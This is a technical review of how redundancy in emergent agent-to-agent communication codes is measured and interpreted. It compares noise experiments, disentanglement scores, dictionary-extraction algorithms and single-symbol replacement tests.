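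Some arithmetic on the accuracy figures can still show that redundancy exists. The test set was ImageNet's official validation set, which has 50,000 images. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, so a message can contain at most that much information about which test image the sender saw.

Now suppose that the five surviving symbols sort the images into groups of equal size, and that the receiver guesses among the candidates in the right group. If the group contains d wrong candidates on average, accuracy is approximately

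(1 − e⁻ᵈ)/d.

An accuracy of 75% requires d to be about 0.6. With 4,095 wrong candidates, that means nearly 6,800 groups, or 12.7 bits. The erased positions were chosen at random, so the other five symbols should be equally informative on average. The two halves would then total 25.4 bits, but the whole message can carry at most 15.6. At least 9.8 bits must therefore be available from either half, by the lower limit on redundancy in the previous section.

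This estimate assumes equal groups. Fano's inequality, a standard bound that links error rates to information, does not need that assumption, but it guarantees only 8.2 bits per half, so the guaranteed overlap is less than one bit. The noise-trained messages are therefore redundant, but the accuracy figures do not determine how redundant they are.

For the new receivers, the same conversion gives about 10.6 bits per half with the noise-free sender and 10.9 with the noise-trained one. Both are well above 7.8 bits, half of the maximum, so the noise-free messages probably contain substantial redundancy too. That would not be surprising, since ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20 can hold up to 43 bits and the sender has to fill every position. Vital and colleagues are probably right that their agents' messages are redundant, but their evidence that noise caused the redundancy is much weaker.

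The overlap can also exist without repeated symbols. A sender could protect its ten positions the way the message (C, S, C ⊕ S) does, and someone searching for two positions that encode the same attribute would find none.

### Entropy of the messages

Klamra and colleagues looked at the messages directly. Their sender sends messages with a maximum length of two, three, four or five symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the receiver picks the target out of five candidates. The objects are either lists of attributes of real concepts or small images of coloured shapes. The channel erases or deletes each symbol with a probability between 0 and 0.30. The researchers trained 20 sender-receiver pairs in each condition.

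They measure Shannon redundancy, adjusting the maximum entropy for the sender's message lengths. In most conditions, the redundancy of the sent messages fell as noise increased. Messages generally did not get longer either, and with erasures they became slightly shorter. The exception was deletion with attribute lists, where messages grew to almost the maximum length while redundancy per symbol dropped. The redundancy of the received messages did rise with noise, but a channel that removes symbols cannot add copies of a fact, so this rise is not evidence about the sender's strategy.

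Compositionality increased in some conditions, as measured by topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two messages differ and how much the objects they describe differ. Moderate erasure noise raised compositionality for attribute lists, with no clear pattern for images. Intermediate and high levels of deletion noise raised it for images but barely affected it for attribute lists. A compositional message can withstand some damage without repeating anything, since a receiver that gets only "red" or only "hat" from "red hat" can still narrow down the candidates.

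Robustness to erasure is weak evidence of redundancy in a game with five candidates and much stronger evidence in a game with thousands. Suppose that there are eight equally common colours, that the candidates' colours are independent, and that an erasure leaves only the colour in the message. With five candidates, the receiver can rule out those of a different colour and guess among the rest. It will be right 78% of the time, even though the original message contained each attribute only once. With 4,096 candidates, about 500 would share the target's colour, and the receiver would almost always be wrong.

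Klamra and colleagues also damaged the messages after training by deleting, replacing or reordering symbols. In most settings, pairs trained with noise lost less accuracy than pairs trained without it, which resembles the result Vital and colleagues reported. Redundancy, as measured by entropy, did not rise to match, so Klamra and colleagues argue that compositionality or other features may explain the robustness. But with erasure noise, attribute lists and longer messages, stronger noise in training made the pairs less robust to deletion.

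Noise can also change what the agents communicate about. When the inputs were images, senders exposed to more noise often conveyed the object's location more than its shape or colour. Agents can also cope with a noisy channel by concentrating on fewer facts, without repeating information or using a more compositional code.

### A measure that can fall while the copies remain

Shannon redundancy is an imperfect test for copies in these experiments, because the senders choose their symbols at random from learned probabilities. The entropy of a message has two parts,

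H(M) = I(T;M) + H(M|T),

where T is the target object. The first part is information about the object, and the second is synonymy. An increase in either one lowers Shannon redundancy.

Suppose the vocabulary has four symbols and a message repeats the colour three times. If red is always 0 and blue always 1, the entropy is one bit out of a possible six, so Shannon redundancy is 83%. Now suppose the sender chooses at random between 0 and 2 for red, and between 1 and 3 for blue, separately at each position. Each position still reveals the colour perfectly, but the random choices add three bits of entropy. Shannon redundancy therefore falls to 33%, even though the message still contains three copies of the colour.

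Something like this appears to have happened with deletion noise and attribute lists. Klamra and colleagues report that in this condition the entropy of the sent messages rose with noise while their information about the target fell. The difference between the two, H(M|T), must have risen, which means the senders used more varied messages for the same target. The lower redundancy per symbol in this condition therefore doesn't show that they repeated facts less.

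The explanation does not cover every condition. With erasure noise, both entropy and information about the target fell as noise increased, and the messages became shorter. Klamra and colleagues suggest that the shorter messages may explain the lower redundancy. Fewer positions leave less room for copies, so here the finding counts against the idea that senders protect their messages by repeating information. Measuring how much information two positions share about one attribute would test this idea more directly than entropy or accuracy.

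### What could explain the disagreement

The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Vital and colleagues | Klamra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | Erasure, probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Erasure or deletion, probability 0 to 0.30 |
| Message length | Always 10 symbols | Variable, with a maximum of 2 to 5 |
| Vocabulary | 20 | 10 |
| Candidates in training | 16 to 1,024 | 5 |
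| Training method | REINFORCE for both networks | Gumbel-Softmax |
| Objective | Correct image only | Correct object, shared attributes and a small length cost |
| Evidence of redundancy | Accuracy after erasure | Entropy of sent messages |

Stronger noise alone cannot explain the split, because Vital and colleagues found about as much robustness after training with an erasure probability of 0.25, which is within the range Klamra and colleagues covered. The kind of noise alone can't explain it either, because both groups used erasures. Klamra and colleagues also retrained 20 pairs per condition without the length cost and found similar redundancy, which ruled out that cost as the main cause.

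Message length is a more plausible factor. A maximum of two symbols gives fewer than seven bits, which is too little to give each of the 402 training concepts its own message, let alone repeat anything. Five symbols allow about 16 bits. Choosing correctly among five random candidates 90% of the time takes a little over four bits, so the longest messages had room for copies. Redundancy per symbol rose with maximum length, which is consistent with spare capacity mattering more than noise. But a sender with ten compulsory positions has to put something in each, whereas a variable-length sender can stop early. Neither group trained the same agents with both fixed and variable lengths.

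The sender has to communicate more when there are more candidates. Vital and colleagues trained noisy pairs with either 16 or 1,024 candidates, then tested both with 4,096. The pair trained on 16 candidates fell from 27% accuracy on a clean channel to 14% with an erasure probability of 0.5, keeping about half of its accuracy. The pair trained on 1,024 fell from 97% to 68%, keeping about 70%. Training on a harder game seems to produce codes that withstand erasure better, and the game with five candidates was easier than any of these. Because the test again measured accuracy, we can't tell whether the messages had become more redundant.

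The training objective may matter most for the compositional part of the result. Vital and colleagues gave no credit for choosing a similar but wrong image. Klamra and colleagues gave partial credit for choosing an object that shared attributes with the target, which reduces the penalty for losing one attribute and rewards a code that conveys attributes separately. In preliminary experiments, they found that rewarding only the correct choice rarely led to compositional communication. They do not report how that reward affected redundancy under noise.

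REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax could also lead to different codes. With REINFORCE, Vital and colleagues added a small bonus for varied symbols to encourage exploration, whereas Gumbel-Softmax training tends to reduce entropy. Klamra and colleagues also had to apply noise to blended symbols during training, and they point out that the several reasonable ways to do this could affect communication differently. Neither study isolates the effect of the training method.

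Much of the conflict may therefore come from the measures. Accuracy after erasure rises if the receiver becomes more tolerant of erasure, even if the messages stay the same. Shannon redundancy falls if the sender uses more synonyms, even if the copies remain. The results with retrained receivers reduce the disagreement considerably, because they suggest that noise changed the senders' messages much less than the headline accuracies imply. Long messages can then be redundant even if noise adds little redundancy.

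### Redundant dimensions in continuous messages

Some cooperating agents exchange lists of real numbers instead of discrete symbols. Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, studied such agents in cooperative tasks, mostly battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent uses an encoder to combine its teammates' messages into a single list of numbers called an embedding. Sun and colleagues use the term "dimensional redundancy" for overlap in the information that several entries, or dimensions, of this embedding contain.

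They compared two existing methods, one in which agents share everything and one that filters messages before sending. Plots from one StarCraft task showed many similar dimensions in both, so filtering at the sender had not removed the overlap. Their remedy adds a term to the training loss:

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

Two slightly different copies of the encoder process the same messages, and Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between dimension i of one copy's output and dimension j of the other's. The first sum keeps each dimension stable when the encoder changes slightly. The second, weighted by λ, pushes the correlation between different dimensions towards zero. Removing this term from the full method reduced performance on the same StarCraft task. Adding the full method to the filtering approach raised its win rate from 62% to 75%, but the full method also learns to reduce the influence of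 irrelevant dimensions, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the redundancy term.

This is evidence about the receiver's internal representation, and the messages may be less redundant. The encoder can spread one number over several dimensions. Two teammates who observe the same enemy will also send overlapping messages, even if each mentions it only once. Correlated attributes similarly create overlap between positions that encode different things.

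Correlation can also miss overlap between dimensions. If one dimension contains x, another contains x², and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the two dimensions have zero correlation even though the first completely determines the second, so the loss term would not penalize them.

Sun and colleagues also set randomly chosen dimensions to zero and found that some of the reduced embeddings performed better than the complete ones. They conclude that some dimensions contain harmful information. Among many random choices, a few will beat the original by luck, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Removing a spare copy should leave performance unchanged, so an improvement is a sign of interference between dimensions rather than redundancy.

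## Giving each symbol or position a meaning

The obvious way to explain an unknown code is to write a dictionary for it. Each entry gives the meaning of one piece of the message, such as "7 in the first position means red", and is supposed to hold whatever the rest of the message contains. A dictionary is a single-feature explanation because it interprets each symbol or position independently of the others.

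Disentanglement scores estimate how well a dictionary of symbol or position meanings would fit a code, and extraction algorithms produce the dictionary. Both work from a list of messages and the objects that prompted them, and neither uses data from the receiver. The voted-copies and ignored-copies codes have the same messages, so every tool in this section gives the same result for both.

### Two scores that measure opposite things

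Chaabouni and colleagues introduced positional disentanglement, or posdis, to measure whether each position deals with only one attribute. For position j, let a₁ be the attribute about which the symbol mⱼ gives the most information, and a₂ the runner-up. With n positions,

posdis = (1/n) Σⱼ [I(mⱼ;a₁) − I(mⱼ;a₂)] / H(mⱼ).

The score ignores positions with zero entropy, where the symbol never changes. It reaches 1 when every remaining position is informative about a single attribute and nothing else affects the choice of symbol.

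They based it on the mutual information gap, or MIG, which comes from research on how networks represent their inputs internally. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) proposed the MIG for networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) writes it out, the score finds the two entries in the list that are most informative about each attribute. Applied to messages, with p as the most informative position for attribute A and q as the runner-up, the gap for that attribute is

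[I(mₚ;A) − I(m_q;A)] / H(A),

and the MIG is the average over all attributes.

Posdis and the MIG have similar formulas, but posdis compares two attributes at one position, while the MIG compares two positions for one attribute. In the voted-copies code (C, C, C, S), position 1 has one bit of entropy and carries one bit about colour and none about shape, so it scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The other positions also score 1, so posdis is perfect. The MIG's gap for colour is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, because the two most informative positions each carry one bit about colour.

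| Code | posdis | Gap for colour | Gap for shape | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted or ignored copies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Padding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The value of 1 for padding assumes that the average covers only the two positions that vary. Dividing by all four positions would give 0.5.

Posdis gives the copies and the padding the same score, so it cannot show whether a code contains the colour once or three times. The MIG gives those two different scores, but it gives the copies the same score as the parity code, where no single position carries any information about colour. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* interprets a small gap as a sign of entanglement, meaning that the representation mixes factors together. That would be wrong for the voted copies, which are arguably the easiest of these codes to read because a reader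 can find the colour in any of three places.

A gap of zero can also occur without copies or joint coding. Chaabouni and colleagues constructed a small language with two attributes. The first two positions encode the first attribute's four values as 0 0, 0 1, 2 0 and 2 1, and the third position encodes the other attribute. Posdis is 1, but the first attribute's gap is zero because the first two positions each give a different one of the two bits needed to identify its value.

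A high MIG can mislead too. Suppose one symbol with four possible values identifies the whole object, and padding fills the remaining positions. Only that symbol's position gives information about colour or shape, so the MIG is 1, but posdis is 0 because the symbol is equally informative about both attributes. *FAVAE* (2019), a study of disentanglement in sequences, reports this problem on simple data and excludes cases in which one variable holds everything. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such scores, describes the MIG as a test of compactness, meaning that only one part of the code expresses each attribute. The MIG does not directly test whether each part expresses only one attribute.

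The MIG does not detect copies that are spread over several positions. For the message (C, S, C ⊕ S), the gap is 1 for both attributes, and posdis is 2/3 because the third position is uninformative on its own.

Synonyms affect only posdis. If a sender has two equally common symbols for each colour, a position has two bits of entropy but gives one bit about colour, so it scores 0.5 even though a reader could translate every symbol correctly.

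Posdis and MIG are often similar on trained codes. For the three-position code that Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed by hand, posdis was 0.70, and the published information values imply a MIG of about 0.60. The overlap between positions 1 and 2 lowers the gap for attribute 2 to 0.47. Their inscrutable code had a posdis of 0.05 and an implied MIG of about 0.07.

Of the codes with posdis scores above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations of attributes. New receivers with the original architecture also learned higher-scoring codes faster (rank correlation 0.87). However, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72, so a low score is weak evidence of how well a code works. If the score is high, a reader can label the positions by attribute, but can't tell from the score how many positions share a label or which of them the receiver reads.

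### Morpheme induction

A morpheme is the smallest meaningful piece of an utterance, like the "-ed" in "played". Boldt and Mortensen designed an algorithm called CSAR (Count, Select, Ablate, Repeat) to find morphemes in emergent codes.

1. It lists every run of adjacent symbols as a possible form, and every combination of an object's attribute values as a possible meaning.
2. It weights each pair by the mutual information between two yes-or-no facts: whether the form occurs in the message, and whether the meaning applies to the object.
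3. It adds the pair with the highest weight to the dictionary. If pairs remain tied after two earlier tie-breaking rules, the longer form wins.
4. It deletes that form and meaning from the records where they occur together, recalculates the weights and repeats. A pair's weight can fall but never rise.

Boldt and Mortensen tested the algorithm on artificial languages with synonyms, noise symbols, shuffled forms and several other complications, but they list no condition with repeated copies. The algorithm's rules are precise enough for us to work out how it should handle them, if we consider only pairs that occur together at least once.

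In the voted-copies code, the forms 0 0 and 0 0 0 each occur in every message about a red object and in no other message, so both have a weight of one bit. The single symbol 0 has a weight of only 0.31 bits, because it also occurs in the message for a blue square, 1 1 1 0. The tie is broken in favor of the longer form, which gives 0 0 0 = red and, in the same way, 1 1 1 = blue. Deleting these forms leaves one symbol in each message, which gives 0 = square and 1 = circle.

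All four entries are correct, and the algorithm has merged the three copies into one form. It deletes that form along with its meaning, which keeps it from counting colour three times. But the merged entry does not show that any one of the three symbols would have been enough.

The same tie-breaking rule can add padding to a dictionary entry. In the code (C, 0, 0, S), the forms 1 0 and 1 0 0 both occur exactly when the object is blue. The rule again picks the longer form, so the dictionary may contain 1 0 0 = blue. This entry looks just like 1 1 1 = blue, although its last two symbols are padding. The pair 0 0 1 = circle ties with 1 0 0 = blue, and whichever is chosen first includes the padding.

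This ambiguity affects published dictionaries. In one trained code, Boldt and Mortensen's algorithm found 7 7 for "not blue" and 6 12 6 12 for "green or yellow". The second 7 could be a copy, filler or an essential part of the form, and the dictionary does not show which. In the five settings Boldt and Mortensen analyzed, average form length ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 symbols. Most of the algorithm's errors on artificial languages added or dropped part of an otherwise correct entry, so the length of a listed form is weak evidence even of where the form ends.

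When the copies are not adjacent, the dictionary doesn't show the second one. Suppose the message is (colour, shape, colour), with 1 or 2 for the colours and 3 or 4 for the shapes, so that a red square is 1 3 1. The form 1 gets a full bit for red and enters the dictionary. When a form occurs more than once in a message, the algorithm deletes only one occurrence, and it removes "red" from the record at the same time. The other 1 remains, but no meaning is left for it to match. The dictionary is therefore correct and complete for the sender's messages, even though it omits the repetition. Boldt and Mortensen mention that forms with gaps, such as "1, anything, 1", could be added, but the search would be much larger.

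Merging also happens in methods that divide messages without using meanings. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) gave agents only eight characters to describe attributes with up to 42 values, so most single characters could not have a meaning of their own. One of its two segmentation methods starts a new unit where the next character becomes harder to predict. In the voted copies, the first symbol determines the next two but not the shape, so this method would divide the message into (C C C) and (S). Both methods require units of consecutive characters, which is also a problem for words like "sang", where the vowel that marks the tense interrupts the root.

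### Rule detection

The ASRD algorithm from Vanderplaetse and colleagues keeps track of positions. It groups the messages by the value of one attribute and looks for positions where the symbol is the same throughout a group. If several positions vary together, it treats them as a combination. Finally, it removes positions that stay constant across all groups, because they cannot distinguish one value from another.

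For the voted copies, the red group contains 0 0 0 0 and 0 0 0 1. The first three positions are constant within the group and change to 1 1 1 in the blue group. ASRD should therefore report the patterns 0 0 0 _ for red and 1 1 1 _ for blue, where the blank can hold any symbol. I again derived these patterns, since Vanderplaetse and colleagues did not test a code with known copies. ASRD also merges the copies, but if they were separated, it would keep their positions, as in 1 _ 1 for red.

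The merged pattern is ambiguous in the same way as a merged morpheme, because the notation doesn't show how many of the symbols a reader needs. In the small language described earlier, which splits an attribute over two positions, ASRD would report 0 1 _ for one value, and a reader would need both symbols to identify that value. In 0 0 0 _, a reader needs only one of the three.

ASRD handles padding better. One of the trained senders that Vanderplaetse and colleagues studied describes pairs of shapes with messages of the form

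13-12-XX-10-10-10-10-10-YY-ZZ,

where only XX, YY and ZZ vary. The five 10s in the middle look like repetition, but they are the same for every image. Their entropy is zero, so they give no information about any attribute. All seven fixed positions are padding, and ASRD removes them, leaving a three-symbol code.

The symbol 10 is sometimes filler in this code, but when XX, YY and ZZ are all 10, the image contains two different filled shapes. A dictionary that listed symbols without their positions would have to give 10 one entry for both uses. None of the patterns conveys how the two shapes are arranged, which is one of the three attributes. Receivers picked the right image only about 24% of the time in this condition, so a code can work badly even when its rules are readable.

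ASRD requires a symbol to stay constant, so it finds no colour rule for the parity code, where each of the first three positions varies within both colour groups. It would also miss three perfect copies of the colour if the sender chose at random between two symbols for red at each position. Vanderplaetse and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping any message that makes up less than 15% of those for a given combination of attributes, but this doesn't remove common synonyms.

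On photographs, their agents were about 95% accurate, but the rules were much less informative. For one sender, each rule used all eight variable positions to identify a single value, such as a string of 4s and 18s for skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues call this code holistic. Such a string could encode the value several times, or every symbol could be needed to identify it, and we can't tell which from a list of constant patterns.

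### Pointwise association

Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, scored the association between particular symbols and particular meanings. For a piece of message f and a meaning a, normalised pointwise mutual information is

NPMI(f,a) = log₂[p(f,a) / (p(f)p(a))] / [−log₂ p(f,a)].

The score is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. Pieces that score above a chosen threshold enter the dictionary.

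In the voted copies, a 0 in position 1 and the colour red each have probability 1/2, and they always coincide, so their score is log₂(0.5/0.25) divided by −log₂ 0.5, which is 1. A 0 in position 2 or 3 also scores 1, as do the pair 0 0 in positions 1–2 or 2–3 and the run 0 0 0. This method therefore lists six entries for red, one for each copy and each run of copies.

The measure handles joint coding and synonyms poorly. In the parity code, single symbols and pairs from the first three positions score 0 for colour. The run 0 0 0 in those positions always means red, but it scores only 1/3 because the sender expresses red in three other ways just as often. A threshold of 0.5, which Lipinski and colleagues used for several of their dictionaries, would exclude this run.

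These derivations give each method a characteristic treatment of copies and padding.

| Method | Adjacent copies | Separated copies | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morpheme induction | Merges them into one form | Keeps one and discards the others | May include it in a form |
| ASRD | Merges them into one pattern | Merges them, keeping their positions | Removes it |
| NPMI | Lists each copy and each run | Lists each copy | Gives it no entry of its own |

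Lipinski and colleagues trained 16 pairs of agents on a game about relative position. The sender sees five numbers from a longer sequence, with the target number masked, and the receiver sees the whole sequence without knowing which number is the target. Each message has three symbols. In one code, the message 7 0 2 means that the target is two places to the right of the number 18. The 7 means "two to the right" and the 0 2 means "18".

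Another part of their dictionary contains what look like real copies. The message 11 11 11 means that the target is first in the sequence, and 0 11 11 means that it is second. In a run they describe, 11 appears in no other messages, so an 11 in position 2 is enough to tell a reader that the target is first or second. The 11 in position 3 repeats that information, and only position 1 distinguishes the two cases. The dictionary hides this structure by listing both messages as indivisible units, although Lipinski and colleagues do note that a single symbol could replace each one.

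They also tested their dictionaries on the receivers, which few studies of this kind do. They composed messages from the entries, created situations that those messages should describe, and recorded how often the receivers chose correctly. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Entries used | Average accuracy | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for the ends of the sequence | 90% | 94% |
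| Whole messages for a number and its place | 36% | 37% |
| Composed messages, number only | 22% | 28% |
| Composed messages, number and place | 30% | 78% |

The whole messages for the ends of the sequence are reliable, but they cover only 1% to 2% of situations. The composed messages were much less accurate on average than the agents' own messages, which gave every pair over 98% accuracy. Missing dictionary entries cannot explain this, because the tests included only situations the dictionary could describe. Lipinski and colleagues also chose their thresholds to maximize accuracy in these tests, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They suggest that the meaning of some symbols depends on the rest of the message, or that the agents combine symbols in a more complex way than placing them side by side.

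### One dictionary for several training runs

A dictionary would be more useful if it applied to more than one pair of agents. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) tested whether one could, using 25 pairs trained from different random starting weights, or seeds. In each pair, an aerial observer knows which of four sectors contains a goal and sends one of four symbols at each step to a ground vehicle that has to drive there.

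Chauhan and Bera conclude that the symbols encode a mix of the goal's sector and the direction in which the vehicle needed to steer. A lookup table from symbols to sectors beat always guessing the most common sector by 17.6 percentage points, and a table from symbols to steering directions beat always guessing the most common direction by 16.7 points. Sector and direction are related, since the direction to the goal depends on the goal's sector and the vehicle's position.

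Sender-receiver pairs trained together succeeded in 98% of episodes. When Chauhan and Bera paired each sender with every receiver from a different seed, success fell to 14% across the 600 combinations. They then looked for a relabelling of the symbols that would translate one code into another. The best single relabelling recovered 17% of the lost performance, but a shuffled control recovered 9%, so part of that gain was an artefact. They estimated with 95% confidence that at least 77% of the loss remained unrecovered.

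A decoder that guessed the sector from the symbol gave a similar result. It was right 53.5% of the time on the seed it was fitted to, 27.1% on other seeds, and 41.6% on those seeds after relabelling. Always guessing the most common sector would have been right 44.5% of the time.

Chauhan and Bera's theorem predicts that optimal codes for such tasks should be mutually readable if the relabelling can differ between contexts. In practice, letting it differ made the result slightly worse. They attribute this to the test, because two of their four contexts averaged only about nine and two steps, too few to estimate a relabelling. The theorem also applies only to optimal codes, which training may not find.

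Even within one seed, the decoder beat the fixed guess by only nine points, while the vehicle reached the goal in 98% of episodes. The vehicle observes its own position and receives a new symbol at every step, for up to 160 steps. It can combine these, so several symbols together may identify the sector even when no single symbol does. The experiment does not measure how much successive symbols repeat.

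Redundancy would create a further obstacle for longer messages. Suppose one sender uses the layout (C, C, C, S) and another uses (C, S, S, S). Both use 0 and 1 in the same way, so no symbols need relabeling. But the second sender's message for a red circle is 0 1 1 1, and a receiver trained with the first sender would take the majority of the first three symbols and answer "blue circle".

### The case for one-symbol meanings, and where copies break it

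A dictionary of single symbols is short, needing at most 300 entries for the three-position code with 100 symbols, which has a million possible messages. Anyone can check an entry against new messages, and a wrong entry will eventually fail. Many entries also work. Lipinski and colleagues measured 90% success for some whole messages, and a single position let Chaabouni and colleagues' receiver identify one attribute 89% of the time.

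Interpreting the whole message at once is not easy either. *Neural Babel*, a UniReps project report, trained a network to translate complete messages, each a list of 12 numbers, into short rules such as "red and circle". The agents were 99.6% accurate, but the translator got the whole rule right only 38% of the time, or 43% when different rules that selected the same objects were also accepted. Copies of the same information within a message should not confuse such a translator, so it had other difficulties, including a tendency to produce malformed rules.

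A dictionary can still describe the sender correctly when messages are redundant. In the voted copies, "0 in position 2 means red" is true of every message the sender produces, so a reader can rely on it to decode them. The same entry is misleading as an account of how the symbol affects the receiver, because changing that 0 alone leaves the voting receiver's answer at "red".

Suppose a noisy channel turns 0 0 0 0 into 0 1 1 0. The NPMI dictionary has an entry for red in position 1 and entries for blue in positions 2 and 3. These entries have equal scores, and the dictionary has no rule for choosing between them. The ASRD pattern matches neither colour, and morpheme induction has no entry that covers the colour part of the message. The dictionaries for the two codes are identical, even though the voting receiver answers "blue" and the receiver that ignores the copies answers "red".

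## Replacing one symbol at a time

Dictionaries describe what the sender writes and leave out how the receiver reads it. To bring in the receiver, an experimenter can change one symbol in a message, deliver the edited message and compare the new answer with the old one. A position is necessary if replacing its symbol, with the others left alone, changes the answer. When the answer stays the same, it is tempting to conclude that the symbol carries nothing. That argument has three premises:

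1. Replacing the symbol did not change the receiver's answer.
2. If the receiver used the symbol, replacing it would change the answer.
3. If the symbol contained information about the object, the receiver would use it.

Together, these premises imply that the symbol contains no information about the object. But the experiment supports only the first, and redundancy can make the other two false. In the voted-copies code, the receiver uses all three colour symbols, yet changing any one of them doesn't change its answer. In the ignored-copies code, positions 2 and 3 contain the colour, but the receiver never reads them.

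### The four codes under replacement

Suppose the experimenter flips one symbol at a time, from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, and records a 1 if the receiver's answer changes. In a second experiment, the experimenter keeps one of the first three symbols and sets the other two by coin toss.

| Code | Information about the object at positions 1–4, in bits | Answer changes after a flip at positions 1–4 | Colour correct when only position 1, 2 or 3 stays intact |
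|---|---|---|---|
| Voted copies | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 |
| Ignored copies | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Padding | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Parity | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

A symbol can contain information without being necessary, and vice versa. Each colour symbol in the voted copies contains a full bit, but none is necessary. In the parity code, every colour symbol is necessary, although none contains any information on its own.

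The last column concerns sufficiency. A set of positions is sufficient if it determines the receiver's output regardless of the symbols at the other positions. For colour, position 1 is sufficient by itself in the padding and ignored-copies codes. Any two of the first three positions are sufficient in the voted-copies code, and the parity code needs all three. One voted copy is not sufficient because, when the other two are replaced with random symbols, both are wrong a quarter of the time and outvote it.

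The 3/4 figure depends on what the experimenter puts in the other two positions. The receiver is always wrong if both hold the opposite colour, and always right if both are blank and it has learned to skip blanks. The remaining symbol contains one bit of information about the colour in all three cases.

The rows for ignored copies and padding differ only in mutual information. Their receivers are the same function, reading colour from position 1 and shape from position 4, so no edit could distinguish the two codes. Their senders write different messages. The voted and ignored copies have identical senders but different receivers, so only edits can distinguish them. An experimenter therefore needs both mutual information and edits.

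General-purpose explanation software includes the same single-replacement test. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe it as feature ablation. With f as the model's output, x as the input and b as a baseline input that supplies the replacements, the score of feature i is

f(x) − f(x with feature i taken from b).

If f is the probability that the receiver assigns to the correct colour, each of the three voted copies scores 1 − 1 = 0. The scores therefore sum to zero, even though the answer depends entirely on those three symbols. Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss interactions because it replaces features one at a time.

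### When the receiver can do without the fact

The receiver's answer can also stay the same after a symbol is replaced because the receiver did not need that symbol's information in that round. Suppose the message is (colour, shape), the target is a red square and the only other candidate is a blue square. Changing the shape symbol will probably not change the receiver's choice, since the colour is enough to find the target, even though no other symbol encodes the shape.

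In *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, Zhang (2024) argues that agents in referential games with images typically need only one or two symbols to succeed because of a pitfall in how researchers sample the training data. Zhang's algorithm, SolveMinSym, computes the smallest number of symbols a dataset requires. Datasets that required more symbols led to messages with a larger number of effective symbols. The number of necessary symbols therefore depends partly on the candidate images.

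The receiver may also get the fact from another source. To find out why agents in their random-payoff games hardly responded to each other's messages, Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sender's action from what the receiver observes. Leaving out the message barely reduced accuracy, because both agents see the payoffs, which already reveal the action. So the redundancy was between the message and the receiver's own observation. This explanation doesn't apply to reconstruction games, where the receiver gets only the message.

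Lazaridou and Baroni report that high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for a receiver to count as listening. This criterion is reasonable for whole messages but not for single positions. The receiver that votes over three copies of a symbol listens to all three, even though none of them has any influence alone.

### LazImpa

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, applied single-symbol replacement to entire trained codes. They used almost the same game as the study in which senders gave common inputs the longest messages. The game had 1,000 inputs, messages of up to 30 symbols, and a vocabulary of 40 symbols, one of which marked the end of the message. They ran the experiments with six random seeds.

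The study compared standard agents with a modified pair, a "lazy" sender and an "impatient" receiver. The lazy sender's loss includes a penalty of accuracy⁴⁵/10 per symbol. This is less than 0.001 at 90% accuracy and about 0.06 at 99%, so message length has little effect on the loss until accuracy is high. The impatient receiver guesses the input after every symbol, and its loss is averaged over these guesses, which favours messages that put the useful symbols first.

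After training, they took each correctly decoded message and replaced one symbol at a time, leaving the end marker alone. They drew one random replacement for each position and called the original symbol "informative" if the receiver no longer identified the right input.

| | Standard agents | LazImpa |
|---|---|---|
| Mean message length, including the end marker | 29.6 | 5.49 |
| Informative symbols per message | 3.33 | 2.67 |
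| Share of symbols that are informative | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Where the informative symbols are | At the end | At the beginning |

One sentence of the paper gives the share for standard agents as 19%. This is probably a slip, since 3.33 out of 28.6 replaceable symbols is about 12%, close to the 0.11 in the results table.

Rita and colleagues conclude that the standard receiver does not use most of the symbols and that the messages contain almost no information about the input until the end. Their test shows that most early symbols are not the only source of something the receiver needs. It also shows that the code does not work like a parity code across all its positions, because then nearly every replacement would change the answer. But the early symbols could still be padding, copies that the receiver ignores, or copies that it combines by vote.

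A calculation on the messages alone could settle whether they are padding. After training, the sender always picks its most probable symbol, so the input X fully determines the symbol mₖ at position k. H(mₖ|X) is therefore zero, and

I(X;mₖ) = H(mₖ) − H(mₖ|X) = H(mₖ).

A position contains no information only if it holds the same symbol in every message. If the early symbols vary between inputs, they contain information, whether or not the receiver uses them.

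Examples from the earlier study suggest that they do vary. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) prints the messages for the four most common inputs in several codes. In one code, with a vocabulary of 40 and a lower limit on length, the third input is 29 1 8 1 39 39 9 15 10 19 and the fourth is 29 1 36 36 36 36 5 8 13 9. Only the first two symbols match, so any one of the other eight positions is enough to tell these two inputs apart. In another code, with a vocabulary of five, positions 5 to 11 hold a 1 in all four messages, which looks more like padding. Four inputs out of 1,000 are a small sample, and the agents differ from those in LazImpa. Still, the long messages in this kind of game are not simply filler with a short code at the end.

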